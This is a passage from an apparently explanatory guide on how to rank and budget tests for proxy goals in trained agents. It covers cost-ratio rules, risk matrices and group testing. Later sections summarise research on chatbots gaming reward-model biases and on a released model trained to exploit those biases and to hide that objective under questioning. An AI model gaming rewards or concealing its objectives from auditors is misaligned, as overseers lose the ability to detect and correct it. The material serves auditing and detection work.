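The proof assumes that the agent pursues at most one candidate, but it may pursue several. If the candidates are independent, the investigator reaches B with probability R × (1 − p(A)), which multiplies the saving in step 5 by R, so the rule still holds. The rule can fail if the candidates depend on each other in more complicated ways. According to *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), finding the best order is then NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve every large case exactly.

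Several people found the rule independently. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, writes that Price posed the problem in 1959 for factory inspections and proposed comparing every possible order. Mitten then showed that sorting by a ratio was enough. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) also credits Boothroyd and Kadane.

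### What the rule gained with motorcycle mechanics

Kalagnanam and Henrion asked two experienced motorcycle mechanics how they would trace five common symptoms. They also asked how long each check took and how likely each fault was. The table shows one mechanic's answers for an engine that idles poorly because of its carburettor.

| Possible fault | Minutes to check | Probability | Mechanic's order | Order by ratio |
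|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed needs adjusting | 15 | 26% | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 11% | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 53% | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the accelerating pump | 30 | 11% | 4 | 4 |

The mechanic's order would take 50 minutes on average, and the order by ratio would take 32. Most of the difference comes from the air leak, which was the most likely fault and one of the two quickest to check, but the mechanic left it until third.

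Across all the symptoms, the ratio rule reduced the expected time by an average of 14%. Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated the expected times from the mechanics' own estimates, not from timed repairs, so the ratio order was guaranteed to do at least as well as the mechanics' order. The experiment is better evidence that experienced people don't follow the ratio by instinct, although they may have been aiming at something other than speed. One mechanic accepted the new order once he understood the reasoning, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

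The two mechanics agreed on which checks took longer, but disagreed even about which faults were more likely. Kalagnanam and Henrion suspect the mechanics had seen different motorcycles, since dealerships service newer ones than independent garages do. Investigators who have worked with different agents could easily disagree about proxy goals for the same reason.

When Kalagnanam and Henrion varied the estimated probabilities and times, the ratio order kept its advantage until the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Probabilities for proxy goals could well be that far off, so it makes sense to treat candidates as tied if their ratios differ by less than a factor of two or three. A more formal approach is to give each probability as a range. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) does this for a related problem and looks for the testing plan with the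 lowest expected cost in the worst case.

### Adding harm and the chance of detection

A broken motorcycle won't run properly whichever part has failed, but proxy goals differ in how much harm they do, and a test may miss one that the agent really has. Let h be the harm if the agent pursues the candidate and nobody finds out, and d the probability that the test detects the goal if it is there. Each candidate's priority is then

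p × h × d / c.

The ratio p × h × d / c is the expected harm that the test would uncover per unit of cost. The swapping argument also supports ranking tests by this ratio. Suppose the agent is already in use, c is in days, and h is the harm per day until someone finds the proxy goal and fixes it. Testing A first delays B's result by c(A) days, which adds p(B) × h(B) × d(B) × c(A) in expected harm. Testing B first adds p(A) × h(A) × d(A) × c(B). A should therefore go first if its ratio is higher.

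*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes the version without harm, in which someone searches boxes for a hidden object and may overlook it. The best box to open next is always the one with the highest p × d / c, where p accounts for earlier failed searches. Lidbetter credits the result to Blackwell and Black, who found it independently.

In Lidbetter's model, a searcher can look in the same box repeatedly, with the same chance of success each time. Suppose an unrealistic test of an agent detects a goal 30% of the time and costs 1, while a realistic one detects it 90% of the time and costs 4. The values of d/c are 0.3 and 0.225, so ranking by d/c would mean running the unrealistic test again and again. This is a bad strategy because a model that recognised the test once will probably recognise it again. *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems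 Under Imperfect Testing* (Reller, 1987) makes the same point about electronics, where a faulty test often gives the same wrong result again. A second run of the same test should usually get a much lower d.

False alarms also complicate the order. Reller studied an eight-part system in which testing stops at the first positive result, even a false one, and a false alarm costs $100. With false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 9.7%, sorting by p/c gave an expected cost of $25.13, compared with $24.26 for the best possible order. When some of the rates rose as high as 35%, the expected costs were $32.65 and $30.23, so sorting by p/c was still only 8% worse. If a false alarm would cost much more than $100, for example by cancelling a release, the investigator should postpone the tests most likely to raise one or budget for a second test to confirm their positive results.

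### When a test is worth nothing

The formula also applies only if someone will act on the result. Kalagnanam and Henrion describe the value of a test as the expected benefit from better decisions, minus the cost of the test. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the test has no value, however likely or harmful the proxy goal is. This can happen when nobody has the authority to move the release date, or when the team has already decided to retrain the mouse with the cheese in random places, which would probably remove the goal "go to the corner" anyway.

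A high probability can therefore make a test less useful. Suppose a proxy goal would cause a loss of 10 units, retraining would cause a loss of 3 units and always remove the goal, and the test is perfect. Without a test, the team either releases the agent or retrains it, whichever has the lower expected loss.

| Probability of the proxy goal | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a test | Value of the test before its cost |
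|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | release | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10% | release | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 30% | either | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | retrain | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | retrain | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Ranking by p × h is a reasonable guide for candidates doubtful enough that the team would release the agent if nobody tested them. It would put the 90% candidate first, with an expected harm of 9, but the team should retrain without running that test, because it would only confirm what everyone already believes.

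### Four candidates and a fixed budget

In this invented example, every test is perfect (d = 1), and the team would release the agent unless a test found a proxy goal.

| Candidate | Probability, p | Harm, h | Cost, c | Expected harm, p × h | Priority, p × h / c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.02 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

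A goes first and C second. B and D have the same priority. B is fairly likely and moderately harmful, while D is improbable, extremely harmful and expensive to test.

The tie matters when the budget is 20. Following the ranking means testing A, C and B, which uses 7 and covers 5 + 1.2 + 2 = 8.2 units of expected harm. The remaining 13 isn't enough to test D. Testing D alone uses the whole budget but covers 10 units, more than the other three combined.

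The ranking fails here because tests come in whole units. If the investigator could buy 13/20 of a test for D, spending the money in order of priority would be optimal. The investigator should instead compare sets of tests. Four candidates make 16 sets, and even 20 candidates make about a million, which a computer can check quickly.

Rankings also work less well when the benefits of different tests overlap. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that working down a priority list until the money runs out generally isn't the best way to reduce risk if the reductions are correlated. Suppose A is "go to the corner" and B is "go to the right-hand wall". If the test for A is positive, the team will retrain the mouse with the cheese in random places, which would probably remove B too. Testing both would then cover less than the 7 units implied by the table.

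### Why rare, severe candidates need a separate decision

If D's probability is 0.01 instead of 0.02, its expected harm falls to 5, and A, C and B become the better choice. The break-even probability is 8.2/500, or about 1.6%, so a small difference in the probability of an unlikely event can change how the whole budget is spent.

Nobody can estimate the probability of a proxy goal that precisely from judgement. Training more agents could help, but it would take a lot of them. The estimate introduced earlier, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives D a probability of 2% if none of 48 agents follows it, and 1% if none of 98 does. Those agents would also have to face a situation that reveals D, which is the expensive test the investigator hoped to avoid.

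The people affected may also disagree with the formula, under which a 2% chance of losing 500 units is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 10. That may be fair if the loss is money and the organisation can absorb it. But a small chance of losing somebody's life, or the only copy of a dataset, isn't equivalent to steady minor damage.

It makes more sense to take candidates like D out of the ranking and decide about each one separately. The criterion should be the harm alone, such as any outcome that nobody could reverse, so that an uncertain probability can't push a candidate back into the queue. For each one, the people responsible for the agent have three options:

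- pay for the test from a separate budget
- make the harm impossible, or at least much smaller, by some other means
- accept the risk in writing, with a name and a reason.

The second option is easy to overlook because it isn't a test. If D would lead a robot to destroy equipment, a mechanical stop costing 5 might prevent most of the damage. That would be cheaper than a test costing 20, and it would also protect against other proxy goals that cause the same movement.

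The rest of the budget can then go to the ordinary candidates in order of priority. Testing A, C and B takes 7 units of the budget, and with D out of the ranking, their order doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a 1% or 2% probability.

### Gates and worst-case rankings

Teams that want a method with fewer numbers could use a pass-or-fail gate, such as testing every candidate with a probability of at least 10% and a harm of at least 5. In the example, this selects A and B. It drops C because C's harm of 4 is just below the limit, even though C's priority is more than twice B's. It also drops D, which has the most expected harm.

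A gate works better when failing it means the test would be useless, because the agent can't detect the feature or nobody would act on the result. A gate also works for sending candidates like D to a separate decision, since this adds scrutiny instead of removing it.

Another option is to rank candidates by worst outcome and ignore probability. This avoids the probability estimate, which is the least reliable, but it would put D first and spend the whole budget on it, leaving the agent untested for A, which it has a 50% chance of pursuing. The ranking would also depend on how imaginative the assessors were, because almost any candidate can lead to disaster in a sufficiently elaborate story. The UK's National Risk Register limits this problem by considering *reasonable* worst cases and giving each one a likelihood as well as an impact.

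### Multiplying scores from 1 to 5

The most familiar alternative is to score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Engineers do something similar in failure mode and effects analysis, where they list the ways a product can fail and multiply several ratings to get a "risk priority number". The scales for the four candidates might look like this, with higher scores for tests that need fewer resources.

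| Score | Probability | Harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under 2 | over 20 |
| 2 | 5–15% | 2–5 | over 8, up to 20 |
| 3 | 15–35% | 5–20 | over 3, up to 8 |
| 4 | 35–65% | 20–100 | over 1, up to 3 |
| 5 | over 65% | over 100 | up to 1 |

A scores 4 × 3 × 4 = 48, C scores 3 × 2 × 5 = 30, B scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and D scores 1 × 5 × 2 = 10. The first three are in the same order as before, but D has dropped from a tie with B to a distant last. If D's harm were 50,000 instead of 500, its priority under the ratio formula would rise to 50, far above A's, but its score would still be 10.

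Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such scores show only order. As with the harm classes described earlier, multiplying them gives a number with no defined meaning. Krisper also criticises failure mode and effects analysis for letting a good detection rating reduce the overall number, since being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. The cost score has the same fault. A total of 30 could belong to a dangerous candidate that is expensive to test or a mild one that is cheap to test, so the total doesn't measure risk.

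The usual way of building the scales makes things worse for candidates like D. If each step in probability and in harm is five times as large as the one before, candidates with scores of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, or 3 and 3 all have the same expected harm. The products of their scores are 5, 8 and 9, however, so multiplying the scores consistently ranks rare, severe candidates below middling ones with the same expected harm.

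Krisper repeats an example from earlier critics in which a standard US military risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible. The matrix therefore rates the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first releases 52.5 pounds of fuel a week.

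In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. For example, a matrix might divide both scales, which run from 0 to 1, into low and high at 0.5, and rate a hazard as medium risk if one of the two is high and low risk if neither is. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, a hazard with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 gets a medium rating with an expected harm of 0.035. One with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 gets a low rating with an expected harm of 0.14, four times as much.

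A negative correlation is plausible for proxy goals if training contained counterexamples, since those penalise the more harmful goals harder.

The totals also depend on where the boundaries between scores are set. In the example, raising the limit for a cost score of 4 from 3 to 4 increases B's total from 27 to 36, which puts it above C, although C's true priority is still more than twice B's. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel that found the same instability in matrices from the oil industry. One matrix put losses of $20 million and $50 billion in the same category because its top category started at $20 million. The three researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

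Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) defend risk matrices in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* They tested Cox's worst case on 12 infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix put the higher risks in the higher category. The researchers found reversals only after adding four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They conclude that people shouldn't abandon matrices entirely, but should use them only to inform decisions.

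This is a modest defence because the researchers calculated the "true" risks from the same severity categories they used in the matrix, so some agreement was inevitable. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. An investigator could hardly use a category that wide to decide which of ten candidates to test first.

Other replies try to repair the method. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) proposes logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Adding scores then corresponds to multiplying the quantities, which removes the bias against rare, severe candidates. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Participants understood such scales better when the labels also increased by a constant factor, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, than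 when they ran from 1 to 5.

A matrix can also be useful for display, even if it is poor for calculation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for drawing managers' attention quickly to the most significant issues, and a plot of candidates by probability and harm could do the same. For the testing order, though, rough numbers take hardly any more effort than scores. Someone who can place a probability in the band from 15% to 35% can write down "about 25%", along with the band.

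The exception is harm that has only a class, as with the AI therapist that nobody could score. The investigator can then rank the candidates within each class by p × d / c, without giving the class a number. Class 3, which covers lasting harm, already calls for separate decisions. To compare the other two classes, somebody has to state an exchange rate, such as one stalled treatment being as bad as 50 overlong sessions. People may disagree about that rate, but if they multiplied scores instead, they would still be using one without knowing what it was.

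### Testing several candidates with one shift

Some shifts separate several candidates from the intended goal at once. An investigator might build mazes in which the corner, the largest open space and six other suspected targets are all well away from the cheese. If the mouse goes straight to the cheese, it has passed the test for all eight. If it goes elsewhere, the investigator tests each candidate separately to find out which one it was following.

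This is called *group testing*. According to *Statistical Physics of Group Testing* (2007), it began in 1943, when Dorfman suggested testing US draftees for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. A negative result cleared everyone in the group, and a positive one led to individual tests.

Suppose each of the eight candidates has a probability p, independently of the others, and a separate test costs 1. The joint test costs 1.5 because it is harder to build. The probability that the mouse pursues at least one candidate is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, so the expected cost is

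1.5 + 8 × (1 − (1 − p)⁸).

| Probability of each candidate | Chance that the joint test fails | Expected cost with a joint test | Cost of eight separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 2.12 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 4.19 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 6.06 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 94% | 9.04 | 8 |

At 5%, the joint test nearly halves the number of tests. At 30%, it almost always fails, and the investigator runs nine tests instead of eight. The break-even point is about 19%.

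The limit changes with group size and cost. *Group Testing* (2019) shows that if a joint test costs the same as a separate one, Dorfman's method can beat separate tests on average only when p is below about 31%, using groups of three. *A note on the minimax solution for the two-stage group testing problem* (2014) cites Ungar's more general result that no scheme of joint tests can beat testing one at a time when p is above about 38%. Joint tests are therefore best for the many unlikely candidates. The most likely candidates should be tested separately, because including even one in a group would often make the joint test fail.

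If the search stops at the first proxy goal found, the follow-up also takes fewer tests. At p = 0.05, finding the first one after a failed joint test takes about 4.2 separate tests on average, which brings the average total to about 2.9, compared with 6.7 without a joint test. If any proxy goal would lead to the same retraining, the joint test may be enough by itself.

The independence assumption needs checking. If the agent can have only one main goal, the probabilities add up, so eight candidates at 5% give a 40% chance of failure instead of 34%, and the expected cost rises to 4.7. Eight candidates at 30% would add up to an impossible 240%, so the last row of the table makes sense only for agents that can pursue several goals.

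Two candidates can also share some of the work of testing, even if they need different tests. In the cost sheet for the mouse, writing the maze generator and inspecting its images took 6 of the 16.5 staff hours, and a second candidate could probably use the same generator. Ünlüyurt reviews models of this kind, in which each batch of tests has a fixed set-up cost. Suppose two candidates each have an expected harm of 2, and testing costs 4 for either one alone and 5 for both. Each has a priority of 2/4 = 0.5 alone, but the pair has a priority of 4/5 = 0.8. The pair should therefore be tested before a third candidate with a priority of 0.6, even though the third would come before either of them alone.

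### How proxies can mask one another

One proxy goal may hide another, whereas a blood sample from a healthy person can't cancel out an infected one. *Optimum Search Routines for Automatic Fault Location*, which describes testing a whole module of a machine before its individual parts, allows for joint tests that miss a fault or report one that isn't there, but it doesn't cover faults that conceal each other. An agent's proxy goals could conceal each other in at least three ways.

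In the simplest case, two proxies pull in opposite directions. Suppose the mouse is drawn both to the top-right corner and to an open space at the bottom left, and the investigator has put the cheese halfway between them. A mouse that responds to both might pass close to the cheese and eat it, which would look like pursuing the intended goal. The choices of Mini and colleagues' network depended partly on several distances at once, so a mixture of this sort is possible.

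A strong proxy can also hide a weaker one. Suppose an agent has preference scores (in Brown and Young's sense) of 3 for the corner, 2 for open space and 0 for the cheese. It chooses the corner over the open space about 73% of the time, so an investigator who stops at the first proxy found will probably identify the corner as the problem. But if retraining removes only that preference, the agent will still choose the open space over the cheese 88% of the time.

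Finally, the joint shift may remove whatever triggers a proxy, such as a long distance between the fork and the cheese.

Masking lowers the joint test's chance of detection. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of pursuing each of the eight candidates, and the joint test misses 20% of agents that pursue at least one. An agent that passes still has about a 9% chance of pursuing at least one of them. That may be acceptable for candidates that would only slow the mouse down, but a candidate that could do serious damage should have its own test.

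The investigator can reduce the problem by running the joint test in several layouts. For each pair of candidates, at least one layout should put the two in clearly different directions from the mouse's starting point, without the cheese between them. The distances should vary too, in case one of them is a trigger. It also helps to record the mouse's whole route instead of only its endpoint, since a detour towards the corner is informative even if the mouse ends up at the cheese. Extra layouts take very little work once the generator exists.

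## Revising the order and checking what it missed

One test result can change the probabilities of untested candidates. Suppose a mouse that trained with the cheese in the top-right corner has a single main goal, which could be the cheese or one of three rivals: going to the corner, going to the largest open space, or following the right-hand wall. An investigator tests the corner first by moving the cheese to other places along that wall, and the mouse goes to the cheese.

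The test was imperfect because a mouse following a proxy could pass it. A corner-seeking mouse would have passed 20% of the time, perhaps because it heads for the corner only when the cheese is far away. A mouse seeking open space would have passed half the time, because the open space was often next to the cheese. A wall-following mouse would always have passed, since the wall leads to the cheese. To update the probability of each proxy, the investigator multiplies its starting probability by its chance of passing, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.50.

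| Main goal | Before the test | Chance of passing | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 20% |
| Go to the largest open space | 20% | 50% | 0.10 | 20% |
| Follow the right-hand wall | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 20% |
| Reach the cheese (intended) | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 40% |

Before the test, the corner was five times as likely as the wall. Now they are equally likely, and repeating the corner test would detect less than the first run did. If harms and costs are equal, the wall should be tested next.

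The wall's probability rose only because the example assumes the mouse can have just one main goal. If the goals were independent, the corner's probability would fall to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 17%, and the wall's would stay at 10%. The example also leaves out other goals the mouse might have. Their probability would rise too if they made a pass likely.

### When to stop

Testing should stop when the next test would cost more than it would save on average. In the earlier estimates, a corner-seeking mouse lost 0.21 units of reward per maze, and testing one agent for that goal cost about $990. Suppose a unit of reward is worth $1, the mouse would run 100,000 mazes before anyone noticed a problem, and retraining costs $3,000. Finding the goal would then save $21,000 − $3,000 = $18,000. If the test detects the goal 80% of the time and the candidate's probability is 20%, the test saves an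 average of 0.2 × 0.8 × $18,000 = $2,880. At a probability of 5%, it saves only $720. The test is worth its cost when the probability is above about 7%.

Applying this rule to one candidate at a time can end testing too early. Thirty rival candidates at 1% each would all fall below the threshold, but there is a 30% chance that one of them is the mouse's goal. A single test covering all thirty could be worth running even though testing each one separately is not.

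Once the team has decided to retrain the agent because of a positive result, more tests on the old agent are useful only if they affect how the team retrains it, for example by showing which other counterexamples to add. This can justify a few small tests before a large training run.

### Why retraining reopens closed candidates

A pass is evidence about one version of the agent, so the record should list it as "passed on version 3" rather than "cleared". A retrained agent may learn a different goal even if only the random seed has changed, and new training levels change each candidate's counterexample share. An extra training stage can also strengthen a preference that was too weak to detect before.

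Suppose the corner turns out to be the mouse's goal, and the team retrains with the cheese scattered along the right-hand wall. Going to the corner now fails on almost every level, but following the wall still works every time, so the new mouse could learn to do that and still pass the corner test perfectly. Something similar happened when Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a cue and their image classifiers used size instead.

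Repeating old tests on the new version takes little work because the maze generator and baselines already exist. In the mouse example, running the agent in 1,000 mazes took half an hour of staff time, although someone still has to interpret the results.

### What happened when trainers penalised long answers

The most direct experiment on this kind of shift involves chatbots. Developers often train chatbots on a reward model's scores. Because reward models tend to favour long answers, developers sometimes subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied whether removing one bias this way pushes the chatbot towards another.

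They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 600 steps with

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

where a token is a word or part of a word. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran four random seeds for each value, making 12 runs. Then they tested the models on general multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions that required the model to write an answer and state its confidence (TriviaQA).

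| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models also became less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. It had no significant effect on how often the models abandoned their answers under pushback.

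Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The evidence for that shift is weaker than the evidence of harm, because confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while trivia accuracy fell by 15. The researchers did not directly test whether the trained models relied more on sounding confident or refused more questions. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 ran from 29% to 52%. Each run answered 1,000 questions, so most of that width must come from differences between the four seeds.

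The paper also proves that no benchmark made of fixed answers can reliably tell a successful fix from a harmful one. In the example behind the proof, a reward model adds up length, a second bias and true quality. Training raises this reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. Removing length from the reward changes the result by

- change in the second bias = −cov(length, second bias)/β
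- change in true quality = −cov(length, quality)/β,

where cov is the covariance in the starting model's own answers, a measure of how far two features rise and fall together. If longer answers from that model tend to sound less confident, the first covariance is negative and removing length raises confidence. A benchmark built from other models' answers doesn't contain these covariances, so its scores can be identical whether the fix helps or harms.

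However, the paper defines substitution broadly, as any change in another unwanted feature when true quality doesn't improve. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second bias falls, so the label alone doesn't show that a model has swapped one bias for another.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction on five reward models. It cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same question, which are the ones compared when training a chatbot, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. With the correction, one of the reward models chose a correct answer from several to maths problems 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

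A correction can also overshoot without involving a second bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how often reward models chose correct answers to maths problems over incorrect ones, then repeated the test after padding the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose it less often.

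### What this implies for agents

The penalty experiment used one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts, and its setup differs from goal misgeneralization. A reward model scores answers imperfectly, so a chatbot can earn a higher score while getting worse at trivia. But a mouse that earns reward only by reaching cheese would lose reward if it switched to a goal that missed the cheese in the new levels.

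The mouse's reliance should therefore move mainly to candidates that the new levels still don't separate from the cheese. After retraining, the investigator can recalculate every candidate's counterexample share on the new levels and start with the candidates whose share is still close to zero. In the example, following the wall would come first. A better plan is to choose new levels that separate several candidates at once, so that fewer are left for the mouse to learn.

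The evidence from reward models supports retesting other candidates after a fix, but it doesn't show how often a retrained agent learns a new proxy goal.

### Testing a random sample of low-ranked candidates

A ranking can look successful simply because nobody tests the candidates at the bottom. One check is to test a random sample of them. The sample has to be random because people would otherwise choose the candidates that are easiest to test.

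Suppose an investigator tests 20 low-ranked candidates and finds that the agent pursues none of them. If the agent really pursued a share q of such candidates, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

More than one in eight could therefore still be real. If each test detects only 80% of real goals, the limit rises to about 17%.

| Tests with no finds | Upper limit, perfect tests | Upper limit, tests that detect 80% |
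|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 60 | 5% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.2% |

For a single agent with one main goal, finding nothing is even weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the goal is among 200 low-ranked candidates. If it is, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it, and testing has an 80% chance of detecting it if it is in the sample. Finding nothing lowers the probability that the goal is among the 200 only from 20% to about 19%.

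Random audits are more useful when a team pools them across many agents, because the pooled results measure how often the ranking method fails. Fifteen agents with 20 tests each would provide the 300 tests in the table. But even a 1% limit would allow two real goals among 200 low-ranked candidates.

Testing several candidates together may be a better use of the same budget. Ten layouts that each separate 20 candidates from the cheese would cover all 200, though some proxies might mask the effects of others.

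If an audit does find a real goal, it's worth working out why it ranked so low. The cause may be a mistake in that candidate's rule, which affects no other candidate, or a mistake in how the team measured availability, which could have misplaced dozens.

### Planting a known proxy

Another way to measure misses is to train an agent to have a known proxy goal and see where the ranking puts it. For the mouse, one team could place a blue tile beside the cheese in every training maze, then use a decorrelation test to confirm that the trained mouse follows the tile. A second team, which doesn't know about the tile, would receive the mouse and its logs and rank its own candidates. If the second team can run ten tests, the tile counts as a miss when it isn't in the top ten.

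The second team can fail by never thinking of the tile or by listing it but ranking it too low. The record should show which failure occurred, because the remedies differ. A team that finds eight of ten planted proxies has a success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 94%.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested the first of these steps, thinking of the right candidate. Their system shows a language model some sample answers with their scores and asks it what the reward model might favour. To see what the system missed, they planted biases towards three features: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. They added a fixed amount to the reward of any answer with the feature, along with random noise to represent everything else that affects scores.

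The system could still propose the planted feature when the noise was much stronger than the bias. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model wasn't relying strictly on the difference between high and low scores. All three features are familiar, so the model may have suggested them from general knowledge. A fair test should include proxies that nobody would guess, such as going where the number of nearby walls is even.

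The system did much better when many sample answers had the feature and many didn't. However, there were only ten attempts per condition, so even ten successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%. If the pattern also holds for agents, perfect proxies would be hard to find. For example, the wall at the end of every CoinRun level never varied, so nothing in the logs would draw attention to it.

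The system's later steps vary earlier suggestions, so they can reach candidates that the first step missed. On a real reward model, the system began with spelling mistakes and moved on to doubled words, both of which lowered the score. It then tried extra spaces between words, which raised the score. The final version, "triple spaces between words", often scored higher with the reward model, but a second language model, acting as judge, almost always rated it as worse. An investigator could likewise try a few close variants of a candidate before ruling it out.

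Ten of the 17 biases that reached the final test on new prompts held up. Wang and colleagues caution that a chatbot trained on the reward model may never learn these biases, since it might never produce answers that show them. Finding a flaw in a reward model therefore doesn't establish that an agent trained on it has a matching goal.

### A public model with a hidden objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a language model that comes closer to an agent with a planted goal. Its hidden objective is to please reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, for example by recommending films when nobody asked. They built it from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three stages:

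1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited the biases, leaving out all examples of five of them.
3. They trained it to hide the objective under questioning.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often. This suggests that it had learned a general objective instead of a list of habits.

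An automated questioner often got the model to reveal its objective before the third training stage but almost never did afterwards, even when the researchers told the questioner what to look for. Two indirect methods, including having the model write the user's side of a conversation, also stopped working, but the model exploited the biases about as often as before. A behavioural test would still have caught this if the investigator had thought of the right candidate, but a team that relied on questioning would have wrongly ended its investigation. This is another reason to recheck an agent after each training stage.

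Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features. One of the 20 most active features responded where the model was exploiting a bias, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers knew the hidden objective when they interpreted this feature, and they did not have a separate team investigate the model, so they are unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

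This model would be suitable for testing a ranking of candidates, but nobody seems to have used it that way. A ranking that did well on it might still do worse on natural proxies, because the researchers installed this objective with documents that described it, whereas an ordinary proxy goal arises when a feature happens to correlate with reward. Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones, or harder if someone has trained the agent to hide them.

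### Searching for regret without naming candidates

Random audits cover only goals that somebody has listed. An investigator can also search directly for situations where the agent earns much less than it could, then work out why. The best-developed tools for this search come from the regret-based training methods of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which a program called the *adversary* picks the levels.

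The simpler version keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores a level if its regret is high enough to replace one already there. In other rounds, the agent trains on stored levels and the program updates the regret estimates for those levels. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random edits to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited level if it causes high regret. To audit a finished agent, an investigator could run the same search without training the agent.

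The guarantee mentioned earlier, that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization, has a short proof:

1. The adversary can choose any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture that the agent will meet in deployment.
2. The agent's average regret in deployment therefore can't exceed its regret against the worst mixture.
3. The agent can see which level it is in, so a policy that is best in every level is possible. That policy has zero regret against any mixture.
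4. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's regret against the worst mixture is at most ε.
5. Its average shortfall in deployment is therefore at most ε too.

The proof does not depend on a particular proxy goal, so it covers ones that nobody has thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best under every mixture must meet this standard. If the levels the adversary finds fall short of the worst ones by some margin, the guarantee weakens by that margin.

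Step 3 can fail when the agent can't see everything. If two levels look identical but require opposite turns, no policy is best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Once the agent's regret in easier levels is below that amount, it may have no incentive to improve there.

### Where the real versions failed

The adversary can't store levels it never encounters. Each method became less able to find counterexamples as the ordinary generator produced them less often, though the thresholds differed. ACCEL with regret calculated exactly did best, remaining robust in all three mazes when only 0.001% of generated levels were counterexamples.

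When there were no counterexamples, the version of ACCEL that prevented the failure could move the cheese as well as the walls and the mouse. But somebody had to decide that the cheese's position was worth changing. The search doesn't need a list of candidates, but the choice of edits limits what it can find, much as a list would.

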